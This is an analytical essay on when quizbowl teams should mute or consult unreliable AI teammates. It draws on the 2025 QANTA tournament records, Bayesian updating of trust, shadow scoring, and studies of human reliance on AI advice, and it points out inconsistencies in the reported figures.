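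For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Before each task, the researchers also asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. These replies showed how firmly each person held their starting belief, so the researchers could calculate how much that person should revise it after each result.

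Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only 52% as far as the calculation called for. The figure was 47% to 49% when the researchers included people whose replies were less consistent. Here is what moving 52% as far would mean for the team that starts from Beta(7, 3):

| Wrong buzzes in a row | Full update | 52% of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 63.6% | 66.7% |
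| 2 | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 59.6% |

Such a team needs four mistakes, rather than two, before its estimate falls below 60%. Some of that delay is harmless if the mute is permanent, because waiting for a third mistake is sensible anyway, but all of it is wasted if the mute is reversible. The same slowness would also keep the AI muted for too long after it had improved. This extrapolates from people working alone on everyday tasks, and a quizbowl team under pressure may react more strongly to a mistake as absurd as "Willy Wonka".

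Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the AI's accuracy on grammar had no bearing on its accuracy with pictures. But the participants couldn't know that, and they could reasonably guess that a system good at one task would be good at others. This carryover would matter in quizbowl because each 2025 game had a theme. Players who muted an AI in a game about music might underestimate it at the start of the next game, even if the new theme suited it better.

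The participants' choices otherwise followed the break-even logic fairly well. They handed over more questions when they thought the AI was accurate (a higher *p*) and fewer when they were confident in their own ability (a higher *V*). In a model that included both beliefs, their effects were opposite and similar in size (1.92 for the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence, in log-odds), which is about what one would expect if people simply compared the AI's chances with their own. However, they were slow to update their estimates of the AI as evidence came in.

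### Scoring a muted AI and bringing it back

A team that mutes an AI gets no more evidence about its buzzing unless someone records what the AI would have done. In *shadow scoring*, the team records the AI's decisions and scores them as if they had counted, but doesn't carry them out. Biswas and colleagues' experiment included something similar, because participants saw the AI's answer even on questions they had kept for themselves.

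Shadow scoring would be easy in quizbowl. The 2025 AIs produced a guess and a yes-or-no buzz decision word by word, so the first yes shows when an AI would have interrupted, and the guess beside it shows what it would have answered. The 2026 systems must give an answer and a separate signal of whether to commit to it, which serves the same purpose. The organisers already use a form of shadow scoring to evaluate AIs outside live games. To choose the AIs for 2025, Gor and colleagues ran about 60 tossup systems on 80 questions and ranked them by expected points against recorded human buzzes. The 2026 QANTA leaderboard also uses recorded buzzes to simulate competition.

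These simulations can't always determine who would have won a question. If the record shows that a person answered correctly at the 47th word, a machine that would have answered correctly at the 40th wins the question, and one that would have waited until the 50th loses it. But if the person buzzed wrongly, or the machine interrupts with a wrong answer, the rest of the question might have gone differently from the record. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that after a machine's early mistake, the person would eventually have been right. Gor and colleagues faced a related problem when they estimated the value of muting, because an AI that buzzes early and wrong locks out its teammates, and nobody can know whether one of them would have answered correctly. They counted the removal of an early wrong buzz as a gain and left bonuses out of the calculation.

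Muting the AI for a period fills part of this gap. The team can measure the fallback value directly by recording what it scores without the AI on the questions the AI would have taken. The shadow record gives the AI's accuracy on the same questions, so the team can compare the two. The team still can't be certain what the opponents would have done after the AI's hypothetical mistakes.

The team that muted its AI at Beta(7, 5) might find that, over the next six tossups, the AI would have buzzed first on four and been right on three. That would bring the estimate to 10/16, or 62.5%. Four out of four would bring it to 11/16, or 69%. The team also needs to update *V*. If its humans averaged 6 points on those four questions rather than the 4 it had assumed, the AI would need to be right 73% of the time, and neither record would be good enough. (Four questions are far too few to settle the fallback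 value, so a careful team would move its estimate of *V* only part of the way.)

The accuracy at which a team should restore a muted AI depends on whether the team can change its decision later. If it can switch the AI on and off freely, the accuracy for restoring should be higher than the accuracy for muting, for example muting below 60% and restoring above 65%. Without that gap, an AI with an accuracy near 60% would lose and regain the buzzer after almost every question, and each change takes attention. At halftime in 2026, a captain who has already used the one mid-game mute may be unable to mute the AI again. In that case either decision lasts for the rest of the game, and the team should restore the AI only if its accuracy is above the break-even. If the mid-game mute is still available, restoring the AI is safer than keeping it muted, because the team can reverse only the decision to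 restore it. The team can then restore the AI at an accuracy slightly below the break-even.

The 2026 rules don't provide for showing teams a shadow record, so at halftime they would have to judge a muted computer mostly by the buzzes that led to the mute. Its bonus answers help show whether it can answer questions correctly and whether its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but not whether it times its interruptions well. A short display during the game, such as "would have buzzed first four times, right three times", would be enough to fill that gap. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing users this kind of running record, along with the number of examples behind it, because users are slow to update their judgments.

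Excluding an AI stops the team from collecting this evidence. If nobody runs the AI, it produces no imaginary buzzes to score and no bonus answers to judge, so the team's estimate of its accuracy stays where it was. A team that drops an AI it estimates at 58% accuracy, when the true figure is 70%, gives up 1.5 points on every question the AI would have taken and gets no new evidence that it should reconsider. In a tournament, the team may still learn a little by hearing the AI buzz for another team. In most other settings, it would have to run a new trial to find out whether excluding the AI was a mistake.

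## What teams did when they could mute: the 2025 tournament

Teams in the 2025 tournament had no shadow record, so they had to judge their AIs by the buzzes they heard. Gor and colleagues recorded who buzzed on each tossup, at which clue, whether the answer was right, and which AIs the team had already muted. These records are the best evidence so far on how well people use a mute.

### The players, the AIs and the questions

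The 23 human players had competed for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams of up to three people. The teams played 24 games, some in person on June 14 and the rest online a week later, and the average team played about five. The top three teams at each event won gift cards worth $150, $100 and $50. Some players had ties to the project, since QANTA's list of prize winners includes the names of one of the study's co-authors and two people the study thanks for writing questions.

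Entrants in an open competition built the 16 AIs over four weeks, using models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some simply prompted one model for an answer. Another made four model calls for each guess. The first two counted the words and names in the clues, the third supplied an answer, and the fourth adjusted the confidence for how much of the question was still to come. The AIs' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

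The organisers made each AI by pairing an entrant's best tossup program with the same entrant's best bonus program, and the two often ran on different models. The AI with four calls used versions of GPT-4.1 on tossups but DeepSeek V3 on bonuses. Muting it stopped only the tossup program. Because a separate program gave the bonus advice, a wild buzz was weaker evidence about that advice than the players may have assumed.

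How the organisers chose the AIs may also have made muting more attractive. In its call for entries, QANTA (2025) explained that the simulation for ranking tossup programs used the quizbowl scores divided by ten. A simulated program had no teammates who could answer instead, so staying silent was worth zero. A one-in-three chance of being right was therefore enough to justify a buzz, unless waiting for another clue had a higher expected score. An AI tuned to do well in the simulation would buzz too eagerly for a team with good human players, even if its builder had made no mistakes.

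The questions were designed to be hard for AIs. Writers saw AI models' answers as they worked, as they had for GRACE, and built each packet of 20 tossups around a theme such as music, spatial reasoning or wordplay. One question about a rapper had clues that pointed towards Nas, Kanye West and others. According to QANTA, strong players used the full set of clues to work out the right name, while the AIs were often confidently wrong. On a question about Magritte's paintings, people often settled on "apple" about halfway through, but several AIs settled on "skull".

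Twenty-four games of 20 tossups would make 480, but the study's published records cover only 387. The records also include 1,440 responses to bonus parts, exactly as many as 24 full games would produce, so shortened games don't seem to be the reason. Gor and colleagues don't explain the missing 93 tossups.

### Estimating what a mute was worth

To find out whether muting helped, the researchers compared each team's tossup points with an estimate of what the team would have scored if it had muted its AIs at other times or not at all.

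Suppose an AI would be the first to buzz on seven of the 20 tossups, getting 2 and 7 right and 4, 12, 14, 16 and 19 wrong. Nobody else on the team would score on any of the seven. The team mutes the AI after its mistake on tossup 12.

| Choice | Points from the AI's buzzes | Gain over leaving it active |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI active throughout | 2 × 10 − 5 × 5 = −5 | – |
| Mute it after tossup 12, as the team did | 2 × 10 − 2 × 5 = 10 | 15 |
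| Mute it after tossup 7 (oracle policy) | 2 × 10 − 1 × 5 = 15 | 20 |

The first row depends on what the AI would have done on tossups 14, 16 and 19, which the researchers can work out from its word-by-word output. For the last row, they total the points for every possible moment to mute the AI and keep the highest total. The team gained 15 of the 20 points available, or 75% of the oracle's gain.

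### Eight teams gained and one lost

Eight of the nine teams in the tournament scored more tossup points per game by muting than they would have with their AIs active throughout. Their gain was 79% of the oracle's. Gor and colleagues don't give the gain in points, so it could be large or small.

If muting made no difference and each team was equally likely to come out ahead or behind, at least eight of the nine would come out ahead only about 2% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because the teams shared a pool of AIs and played each other, so their results weren't independent.

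This success is consistent with the earlier calculation because teams could choose which AIs to mute. In that calculation, muting an average AI helped only if the humans would get the buzz on about 80% of its questions. But an AI that is right on 30% of its buzzes, the lower end of the AIs' overall accuracy, loses half a point per buzz on average, so muting it helps even if nobody else on the team ever scores.

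The exception, which the study calls T2, was a strong human team that muted too much and lost points its AIs would have won. A strong team has the best case for muting because its fallback value is high. But players who are usually right when they buzz may still stay silent on many questions, and on those a mediocre AI is better than none. T2 may also have been unlucky, since about five games are too few to tell.

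The result would be more informative if the study also reported how teams would have done by muting both AIs before the first tossup of every game. If the AIs were bad enough, this rule would also have beaten "always active", without requiring any judgement. T2's losses suggest that it would have been a poor rule for at least one team, but for the other eight it is impossible to separate the value of good timing from the value of hearing less from a bad AI.

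### What led teams to mute

An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and generally let them answer on literature and military history, where the AIs did well.

These may be two descriptions of the same behaviour. Every game had a theme, so an AI that was bad at music would make several mistakes in a row in the music game, and its team would mute it for those mistakes without considering the topic. To show that players also anticipated mistakes, the researchers would have to compare AIs with equally good recent records on different themes.

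The muting rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme. This could be the share of AIs that teams muted at some point or the share of tossups that the AIs sat out. If it is the share of tossups, then on at least one theme every team muted both of its AIs before the game began and before hearing them buzz on that theme, which would be good evidence that players anticipated trouble. If it is the share of AIs, 100% could mean only that every AI eventually made enough mistakes to annoy its team.

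### Early and late mutes

Only 9% of mutes matched the oracle's timing. Another 73% came later, often after the AI had lost points, and 18% came earlier. The early mutes came an average of 9.8 questions too early, or about half a game.

Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, and they take this as a sign that a few early mistakes led teams to give up on their AIs prematurely. The average can't be right if the other figures are. If the late mutes were late by *d* questions on average, the average delay across all mutes would be

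0.73*d* − 0.18 × 9.8 = 0.73*d* − 1.8 questions.

A late mute is at least one question late, so *d* is at least 1. The average mute therefore can't have been more than about one question early, and it was probably late. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is a reversed sign. If the average mute came 3.4 questions too *late*, then *d* is about 7, which fits the study's remark that late mutes missed by less than early ones. The typical team would then have been slow to mute its AI, and the claim about giving up too early would apply only to the 18%. An unusual averaging method, such as weighting teams equally regardless of how many mutes each made, could also be the cause, but the study doesn't mention one.

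Gor and colleagues give the same figures in the peer-reviewed version, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, so the problem remains. They say they have released the records and analysis scripts, so other researchers should be able to resolve it.

The study's count of about 150 muting decisions is also odd. Each of the 24 games had two teams with two AIs each, and a mute lasted for the rest of the game, so there can't have been more than 96 mutes. Perhaps the count includes occasions when the interface made a team confirm an existing mute. If the timing figures also include these confirmations, a single late mute could appear several times, each time later than the last, and the 73% would be too high.

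A late mute may still be a reasonable decision, because a team, unlike the oracle, can't know how the AI will perform later. In the made-up game, the AI was right on two of its first three buzzes, so no sensible team would have muted it after tossup 7. The team that muted it after tossup 12 would count as late, even though it acted quickly, perhaps too quickly for a permanent mute.

The AI didn't buzz on tossups 8 to 11, so the oracle would score the same by muting it after any tossup from 7 to 11. The team's mute would count as five questions late if measured from tossup 7, but only one if measured from tossup 11. The study doesn't explain how it chose between equally good moments. If it always used the first, many of the late mutes may have lost their teams very few points.

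The 79% figure supports the same conclusion. If an AI's losses were spread evenly over a game, muting it seven questions late would give up at least 35% of the possible gain. The teams gave up only 21%, even counting the early mutes. Either teams muted late during stretches when the AI was doing little damage, or they muted the worst AIs promptly and were slow mainly with those that made little difference.

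### How reliable the estimates are

After a team mutes an AI, the humans play on without it, so the researchers know what they scored. To compare this with leaving the AI active, they only have to work out what the AI would have done, which they can do from its output. Nobody can know what the humans would have answered after an AI's wrong buzz, but this hardly affects the comparison.

The problem is more serious for the oracle because it usually mutes an AI earlier than the team did. Suppose the humans in the made-up game would have averaged 4 points on each of the AI's seven questions. Their 12 points on the three questions after the mute raise the team's gain from 15 to 27. But on tossup 12, the AI's mistake locked them out. If the researchers count only the 5 points that an earlier mute would have saved, the oracle's gain is 32 points, and the team captured 84% of it. If they could also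 count what the humans would have scored, the oracle's best choice would be to mute the AI right after tossup 2, for a gain of 39 points, and the team's share would fall to 69%.

The observed 79% is probably too high for the same reason, and the best moments to mute were probably earlier than the study estimates. The evidence that most teams gained from muting is stronger than the evidence that they came close to the ideal.

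Even that finding depends on the assumption that the humans would have buzzed at the same moments with the AI active, because the researchers didn't randomly assign some teams to play without a mute button. Players who know that their AI may buzz might rush to buzz first, or leave the hard questions to it. The 24 games used only seven packets, so each packet came up in three or four games. If the same AI played the same packet for different teams, muted in one game and active in another, comparing the records of those games could provide a rough check. A proper test would disable the mute in randomly chosen games.

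#### Points the estimate leaves out

Teams win games on their total score, so leaving out the bonuses, worth about 24.5 points each, can change whether a mute appears to help. In the made-up game, muting the AI before the first tossup would gain the team 5 points on tossups if nobody else could answer its questions. But the team would also lose the two bonuses that the AI's correct buzzes would have won, worth about 49 points, leaving it about 44 points worse off. The mute would help overall only if the humans won at least two of the seven tossups themselves.

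The estimate also leaves out what opponents gain from an AI's mistakes. If the lockout lets them win a tossup they would otherwise have missed, they gain about 34.5 points including the bonus, while the AI's team loses 5. Omitting the opponents' gains makes muting look less valuable than it was, but omitting the team's own bonuses can make it look more valuable. Either effect could be several times larger than the points the researchers counted, so some of the eight teams may have gained tossup points from muting without improving their chances of winning.

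#### A small tournament with unusual questions

The researchers combined the in-person and online results because they found no significant difference in muting between them. With only nine teams, they could have missed a fairly large difference. Players also had only about two hours with their AIs at each event. Over several weeks they might have learned to mute at better moments, or become complacent about AIs that had done well.

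Questions written to exploit AI weaknesses also make muting more valuable than it would be on ordinary questions, where the AIs would make fewer mistakes. But the AIs were more accurate than the humans by over 20 percentage points on 45% of the bonus questions, while the humans led by that much on only 11%. The tossups may have been less favourable to the AIs, since two of the three packets that QANTA lists as hardest for the AIs were about music and spatial reasoning, where teams muted more.

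The themes probably also made the decision easier. Each game grouped similar questions together, so an AI's last few buzzes were a good guide to its next few. An AI assistant in an office, by contrast, may get a legal question, then a spreadsheet, then a translation, and three mistakes on spreadsheets would be a much weaker reason to expect a mistake on the translation.

### What stronger models would change

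The 2025 AIs ran on models that are now well behind the best available, and the 2026 competition offers little evidence of how newer ones would do. Das and Provath built their system on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from the same generation. It buzzed on 94% of the questions, and its accuracy of 72.5% was close to the 2025 average. They chose a small model partly for speed and cost, because a system has to reconsider its answer each time it receives more of the question. QANTA's leaderboard also gives teams a reason to use a cheaper model, since the cheaper one gets the question when two models buzz at the same point.

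If the AI were much more accurate, with 90% of its buzzes correct, each buzz would earn 8.5 points on average, compared with 7 for a human buzz in 2025. Muting it would then usually lower the team's score, even if its human teammates could always buzz in its place. They would often be unable to, because their opponents would have fast, accurate AIs too.

Teams would also have less reason to mute. If a team muted any AI that made at least two mistakes in its first five buzzes, it would mute a 70%-accurate AI in 47% of games, but a 90%-accurate AI in only 8%. When it did mute the better AI, it would lose more points. With a fallback value of 4 points, the team would lose an average of 4.5 points for each lost buzz, compared with 1.6 for the average AI of 2025. The study's rare but very early mutes would then be a more serious problem than its common late ones.

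Stronger models wouldn't necessarily be this accurate in the tournament. The question writers look for what current models get wrong, and they would write new questions to challenge new models. For 2026, QANTA added photographs, maps and diagrams to the clues. A model that needs a minute of reasoning for its best answer would also be of little use on the buzzer, where it must decide again whether to buzz after every few words.

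Even with a more accurate AI, a team would still have to learn from experience. It would have to estimate the AI's accuracy from a few buzzes, and a weakness is harder to find when mistakes are rare. If an AI is right 95% of the time on most themes but 50% of the time on one, its team will have almost no sign of the weakness until that theme comes up. By then, the team may ignore the first few mistakes because of the AI's good record. In settings where an error does more damage than a lost tossup, those few mistakes could outweigh all the AI's earlier gains.

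## Whether an unreliable AI should keep advising

Teams in the 2025 tournament still saw a muted AI's answers on bonuses. Whether hiding them would have been better depends on how much the advice helped and how well players could tell when to ignore it.

### What the advice added

The players recorded a guess before they saw the AIs' answers, so Gor and colleagues could compare the players' accuracy before and after the advice across 1,440 bonus parts.

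| Whose answer | Right |
|---|---|
| The humans' first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the team's AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each part, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the above, human or AI | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

(In their ACL version, Gor and colleagues give slightly different figures, such as 81.4% for the final answers.)

The rise from 42.8% to 81.7% is worth nearly 12 points per bonus, more than a tossup. Teams also did better than if they had copied the right AI every time. Their final accuracy was slightly higher than the share of parts on which anyone had started with the right answer, so they must sometimes have worked out an answer nobody had proposed. An AI's explanation may have helped by including the right name even when its guess was wrong.

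The 42.8% probably understates what the players could have done alone. Their first guess didn't count towards the score, and they knew help was coming, so they had little reason to work hard on it. On about half the parts they had no answer or weren't confident in the one they gave. The final answer also came after more discussion. A fairer test would have had some teams play bonuses without seeing any AI answers, though extra effort is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 39 percentage points.

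### Advice from muted AIs

Gor and colleagues report these results for muted and active AIs combined, so nobody has shown that a muted AI's advice helps its team. The case for keeping that advice is an inference from the average across all the AIs.

A muted AI's advice may well be worse than average, since an AI that buzzed badly in a game about music was probably worse at the music bonuses too. But a separate program produced its bonus answers, and an AI that buzzes too early may still do well when given the whole question.

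The advice would have to be very bad before it hurt a team on bonuses. It gains the team a part when the humans are wrong, the AI is right and the team adopts its answer. It loses one when the humans are right, the AI is wrong and the team gives up its own answer. Suppose a team has one AI, which disagrees every time the humans are right. In 2025, teams gave up a right answer 12.9% of the time when neither AI backed it, and they adopted a right AI answer 94.4% of the time when they needed one. If the AI is right on a share *g* of the parts that the humans get wrong, its advice helps as long as

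0.572 × 0.944 × *g* > 0.428 × 0.129,

or *g* > 10%. Even an AI that was right on only 30% of all questions, the lower end of the 2025 range, could well clear that bar.

This calculation assumes that players recognise a muted AI's right answers as readily as anyone else's. They may not, because they have just decided that they don't trust it. One player in the tournament advised a teammate to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". It also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a blank, which is true on a bonus but not in most work.

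The tournament's public records could help settle this, since they include mutes, AI answers, first guesses and final answers. The most useful cases would be bonuses played with both AIs muted, because any AI help then came from a muted one. Researchers could also check whether teams rejected right answers from muted AIs more often than right answers from active ones. The sample would lean towards teams with strong human players, since a team with both AIs muted gets a bonus only when one of its people wins the tossup.

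### How often teams misused the advice

Gor and colleagues report an over-reliance rate of 1.7% and an under-reliance rate of 3.9%. They define over-reliance as switching away from a right first guess when at least one AI is wrong, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong first guess when the right answer appears in the AIs' output, including their explanations.

These high rates are approximate at best, because the case counts behind them are too large. The first rate covers 666 cases and the second covers 998, which makes 1,664 cases from 1,440 decisions. Each count is also too large on its own. If the humans' first guess was right on 42.8% of the parts, they were right about 616 times, not 666, and wrong about 824 times, not 998. The study doesn't explain the difference.

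Many of the cases also involved no wrong advice. The two AIs agreed with each other in 421 of the 666 cases where the humans were right, and there were only 62 in which neither AI agreed with the humans. So both AIs gave the right answer in at least 359 cases. Without those cases, the over-reliance rate would be at least 3.6%.

The under-reliance rate has the same problem. The accuracy figures imply that an AI guessed right on only about 550 of the parts that the humans got wrong, so many of the 998 cases probably had no right answer to adopt. At 3.9% of 998, the humans missed 39 right answers, which is about 7% of 550. The 94.4% adoption rate suggests a similar figure, 5.6%.

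The errors become much more common in particular situations:

| | Humans right, then switched to a wrong answer | Humans wrong, and missed a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1.7% of 666 (11) | 3.9% of 998 (39) |
| At least one AI gave the humans' answer | 0.5% of 604 (3) | 64.5% of 31 (20) |
| Neither AI gave the humans' answer | 12.9% of 62 (8) | 2.0% of 967 (19) |

Teams abandoned a right answer about one time in eight when neither AI supported it. With only 62 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 23%. Gor and colleagues attribute these errors to AIs that agreed on the same wrong answer, but according to their own breakdown, all 11 switches happened when the two AIs disagreed.

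In 31 cases, one AI repeated the humans' wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The teams stayed wrong in 64.5% of these cases, which account for about half of all the missed answers. The bad adviser did harm here by agreeing with people, and a team that had excluded it would have seen only the other AI's right answer.

Confidence explains part of the difference, because teams were confident in 21 of the 31 cases. But when confident teams were wrong, they missed the right answer 81.0% of the time if one AI agreed with them and only 8.3% of the time if none did. Excluding the agreeing AI would probably have recovered most of the 20 answers, but that is only about 1% of all bonus parts, far less than the advice gained overall.

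Teams did best when they could judge the answers from their own knowledge. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose their answers. In 307 cases where a right answer was available, a team changed its answer without following an agreement between its AIs. The players relied on their own knowledge in about three quarters of these cases and were right 90.9% of the time. They relied on the AIs' stated confidence only about 11 times and were right in about six.

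Players also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. On the hardest questions, the share of right choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Some of this improvement may reflect different themes or better drafting, but if practice caused it, a team that hides an AI's answers early on loses the chance to learn how to use them.

### When bad advice replaces "I don't know"

The best evidence for excluding an AI comes from experiments in which its advice was almost always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline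 to answer any question.

In the first experiment, some participants had a button to ask the AI. Participants without the button answered "I don't know" or left the answer blank 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. The gap widened to 44% without the button and 3% with it.

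Three further experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. In the last of these, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it did on the 2025 bonus screen:

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
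| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

With money at stake, people without the AI lost an average of 0.7 cents per question, and people who saw its answers lost 6.5 cents. People who saw the AI's answers also gave fewer right answers, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only filling in answers they would have left blank. Across the three experiments, seeing the AI's answers reduced accuracy without money at stake from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

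This is strong evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none, but the film AI differed from a muted quizbowl AI in important ways. It almost never offered a right answer to offset its wrong ones. Its users apparently had no warning that it was unreliable, whereas a team that mutes an AI has usually heard it make mistakes. The film AI's users also didn't have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and had no teammates to object. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on five of the six questions, so the result doesn't mean that current models are usually wrong about films. Whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right remains untested.

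In other research, people were too reluctant to take advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people gave their own judgement too much weight, even after learning how good they and their adviser were. Their results were furthest from the best possible when the adviser was very good.

The two findings are compatible if people keep answers they already have but accept almost anything when they have none. The tournament fits this pattern. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer missed the right one 16.9% of the time, while unsure teams missed it only 1.1% of the time. An unreliable adviser is therefore most dangerous on questions where people know too little to notice its mistakes. If the AI is usually wrong on such questions and a wrong answer is worse than a blank, the team should exclude it.

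### When people defer, the adviser decides

A muted AI's advice can still determine the outcome. When teams studied in 2025 had no answer or weren't confident, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. That happened on about half of all bonus parts. 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers.

The players still had some control, because they often had to choose between two AIs. They also had good reason to defer, since an AI was right in 73.4% of the cases where they were unsure and a wrong bonus answer carried no penalty. But muting an AI to keep it from deciding anything achieves less than a team may think. If the humans always follow the AI's advice on questions where they have no view, muting it differs from giving it full action rights on those questions mainly in that a person has a moment to object.

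That moment is valuable only if people use it to check the AI's answer. A quizbowl player may recognise a wrong composer on sight, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may only be able to check the answer by looking it up, and if they don't, their approval adds nothing.

Many people would listen to an AI that they wouldn't allow to act, so they seem to want a setting between full use and none. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, then chose which, if any, to use for new tasks. Participants chose none 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, but 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

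When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, participants most often (40% of choices) picked an adviser that reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. If people want advice partly to hear the other side, disagreement is no reason to exclude an adviser. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and people who want an AI's advice may not use it well.

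### Answering before looking

Several changes to how people receive advice might keep its benefits while making deference less automatic. One, used in the 2025 tournament, is to have the humans guess first. This gives people something to compare the AI's answer with, makes any disagreement obvious, and ensures that at least one answer doesn't come from an AI.

Answering before seeing the AIs' answers may help explain why players kept 98.0% of their right answers, while the film participants, who didn't have to answer first, lost many of theirs. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and the tournament had no teams that saw the AIs' answers first. A direct test would randomly vary the order.

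Answering first can also make people stubborn. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their evaluations after seeing those of a stronger or weaker adviser. Good advice didn't narrow the gap between strong and weak players, because weaker players lost out by sticking to their first answers. The advisers were human, but the 2025 teams that held on to confident mistakes may have had the same problem.

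QANTA's 2026 rules keep the order but first give each player two seconds to write down an answer alone. This should stop one confident teammate from influencing everyone's first answer. If the team then chooses to look at the AIs' answers and explanations, it has five seconds for discussion, which is enough time to recognise a familiar name but hardly enough to check two explanations.

### An alert instead of an answer

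An AI can also tell people that a decision needs care without telling them what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of help in a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, in which about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, a chess program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

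INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that players did better with either alerts or recommended moves than with no help. Seeing the best move helped most at the time, but players then did worse on the moves that followed. They made more mistakes and took longer to decide, as if they had taken over someone else's plan partway through. One player admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the recommended moves without calculating. Alerts helped less at the critical moment but also improved later moves. They gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, but helped weaker players less.

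Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that recommending the strongest move can lower a player's overall performance, because that move may require follow-up moves the player can't find. Quizbowl answers don't commit anyone to a plan, so this problem probably matters less there than in a long project.

The chess program was also highly reliable, unlike an AI that a team would want to mute. An unreliable AI would sometimes raise needless alerts or miss important ones. But although people lose some time and perhaps some confidence over a false alert, it doesn't give them a specific mistake to adopt, as a wrong answer does.

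In quizbowl, the alert could be a message that the AIs disagree with the team's first guess, without showing what they guessed. The 2025 figures suggest that this would be informative. When a confident team had at least one AI on its side, it was right in 576 cases and wrong in 21. When neither AI agreed with a confident team, it was right in 56 cases and wrong in 157. So a team that learned only that both AIs disagreed would have had about a three in four chance of being wrong, and good reason to think again. (These counts come from the same inconsistent totals as the error rates, so the proportion is rough. Disagreement from a single muted AI would also mean less.)

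However, an alert can't supply an answer to people who have none. The players needed an answer on about half the bonus parts in 2025, so replacing every answer with an alert would have lost most of the gain. Alerts make more sense for people who usually know the subject and occasionally miss something.

### Explanations that cite evidence

If people see the AI's answer, an explanation could help them judge it. Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one online game, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. One player trusted the second AI's citation more because it came from the text of the question, and the team switched to that AI's answer, which was right.

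Players didn't always go by the most useful features of an explanation. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was the best predictor of a right answer, with 76% accuracy. The presence of quotation marks was a better predictor of whether players chose an answer, with 70% accuracy, but it was a weak sign of correctness. Of the leading features, only citing specific clues predicted both correctness and players' choices.

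These are correlations, and the AIs that cited clues may have been better or had easier questions. An AI can also cite evidence for a wrong answer. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. For people like these students, explanations could make an unreliable AI's advice more harmful.

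Quizbowl players can check a quoted clue in seconds because they have just heard the question. Outside evidence, such as a medical study or a court case, is much harder to check, and people who don't check it may still find an answer more convincing because it cites that evidence. So an explanation is a better safeguard when it points to something the reader already has in front of them.

### Charging for advice

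Under QANTA's 2026 rules, a right bonus answer earns 10 points, or 5 if the team looks at the AIs' answers first. A wrong answer earns zero either way. After looking, the team may also abstain, which earns 1 point if nobody on the team, human or AI, had the right answer.

At the accuracies of 2025, the price makes the two choices almost exactly equal:

- Never looking is worth 10 × 0.428 = 4.28 points per part.
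- Always looking is worth at most 5 × 0.817 + 1 × 0.183 = 4.27 points.

The second figure is a maximum because it assumes the team abstains on every part it would otherwise get wrong. When looking did not reduce the score, the same final accuracy was worth 8.17 points.

Teams can do better than either figure by looking only when they need to. Ignoring the point for abstaining, looking raises a team's expected score only if it more than doubles the team's chance of being right. A team that is at least 50% sure of its answer should therefore never look, because even a certain answer would score only 5 points after looking.

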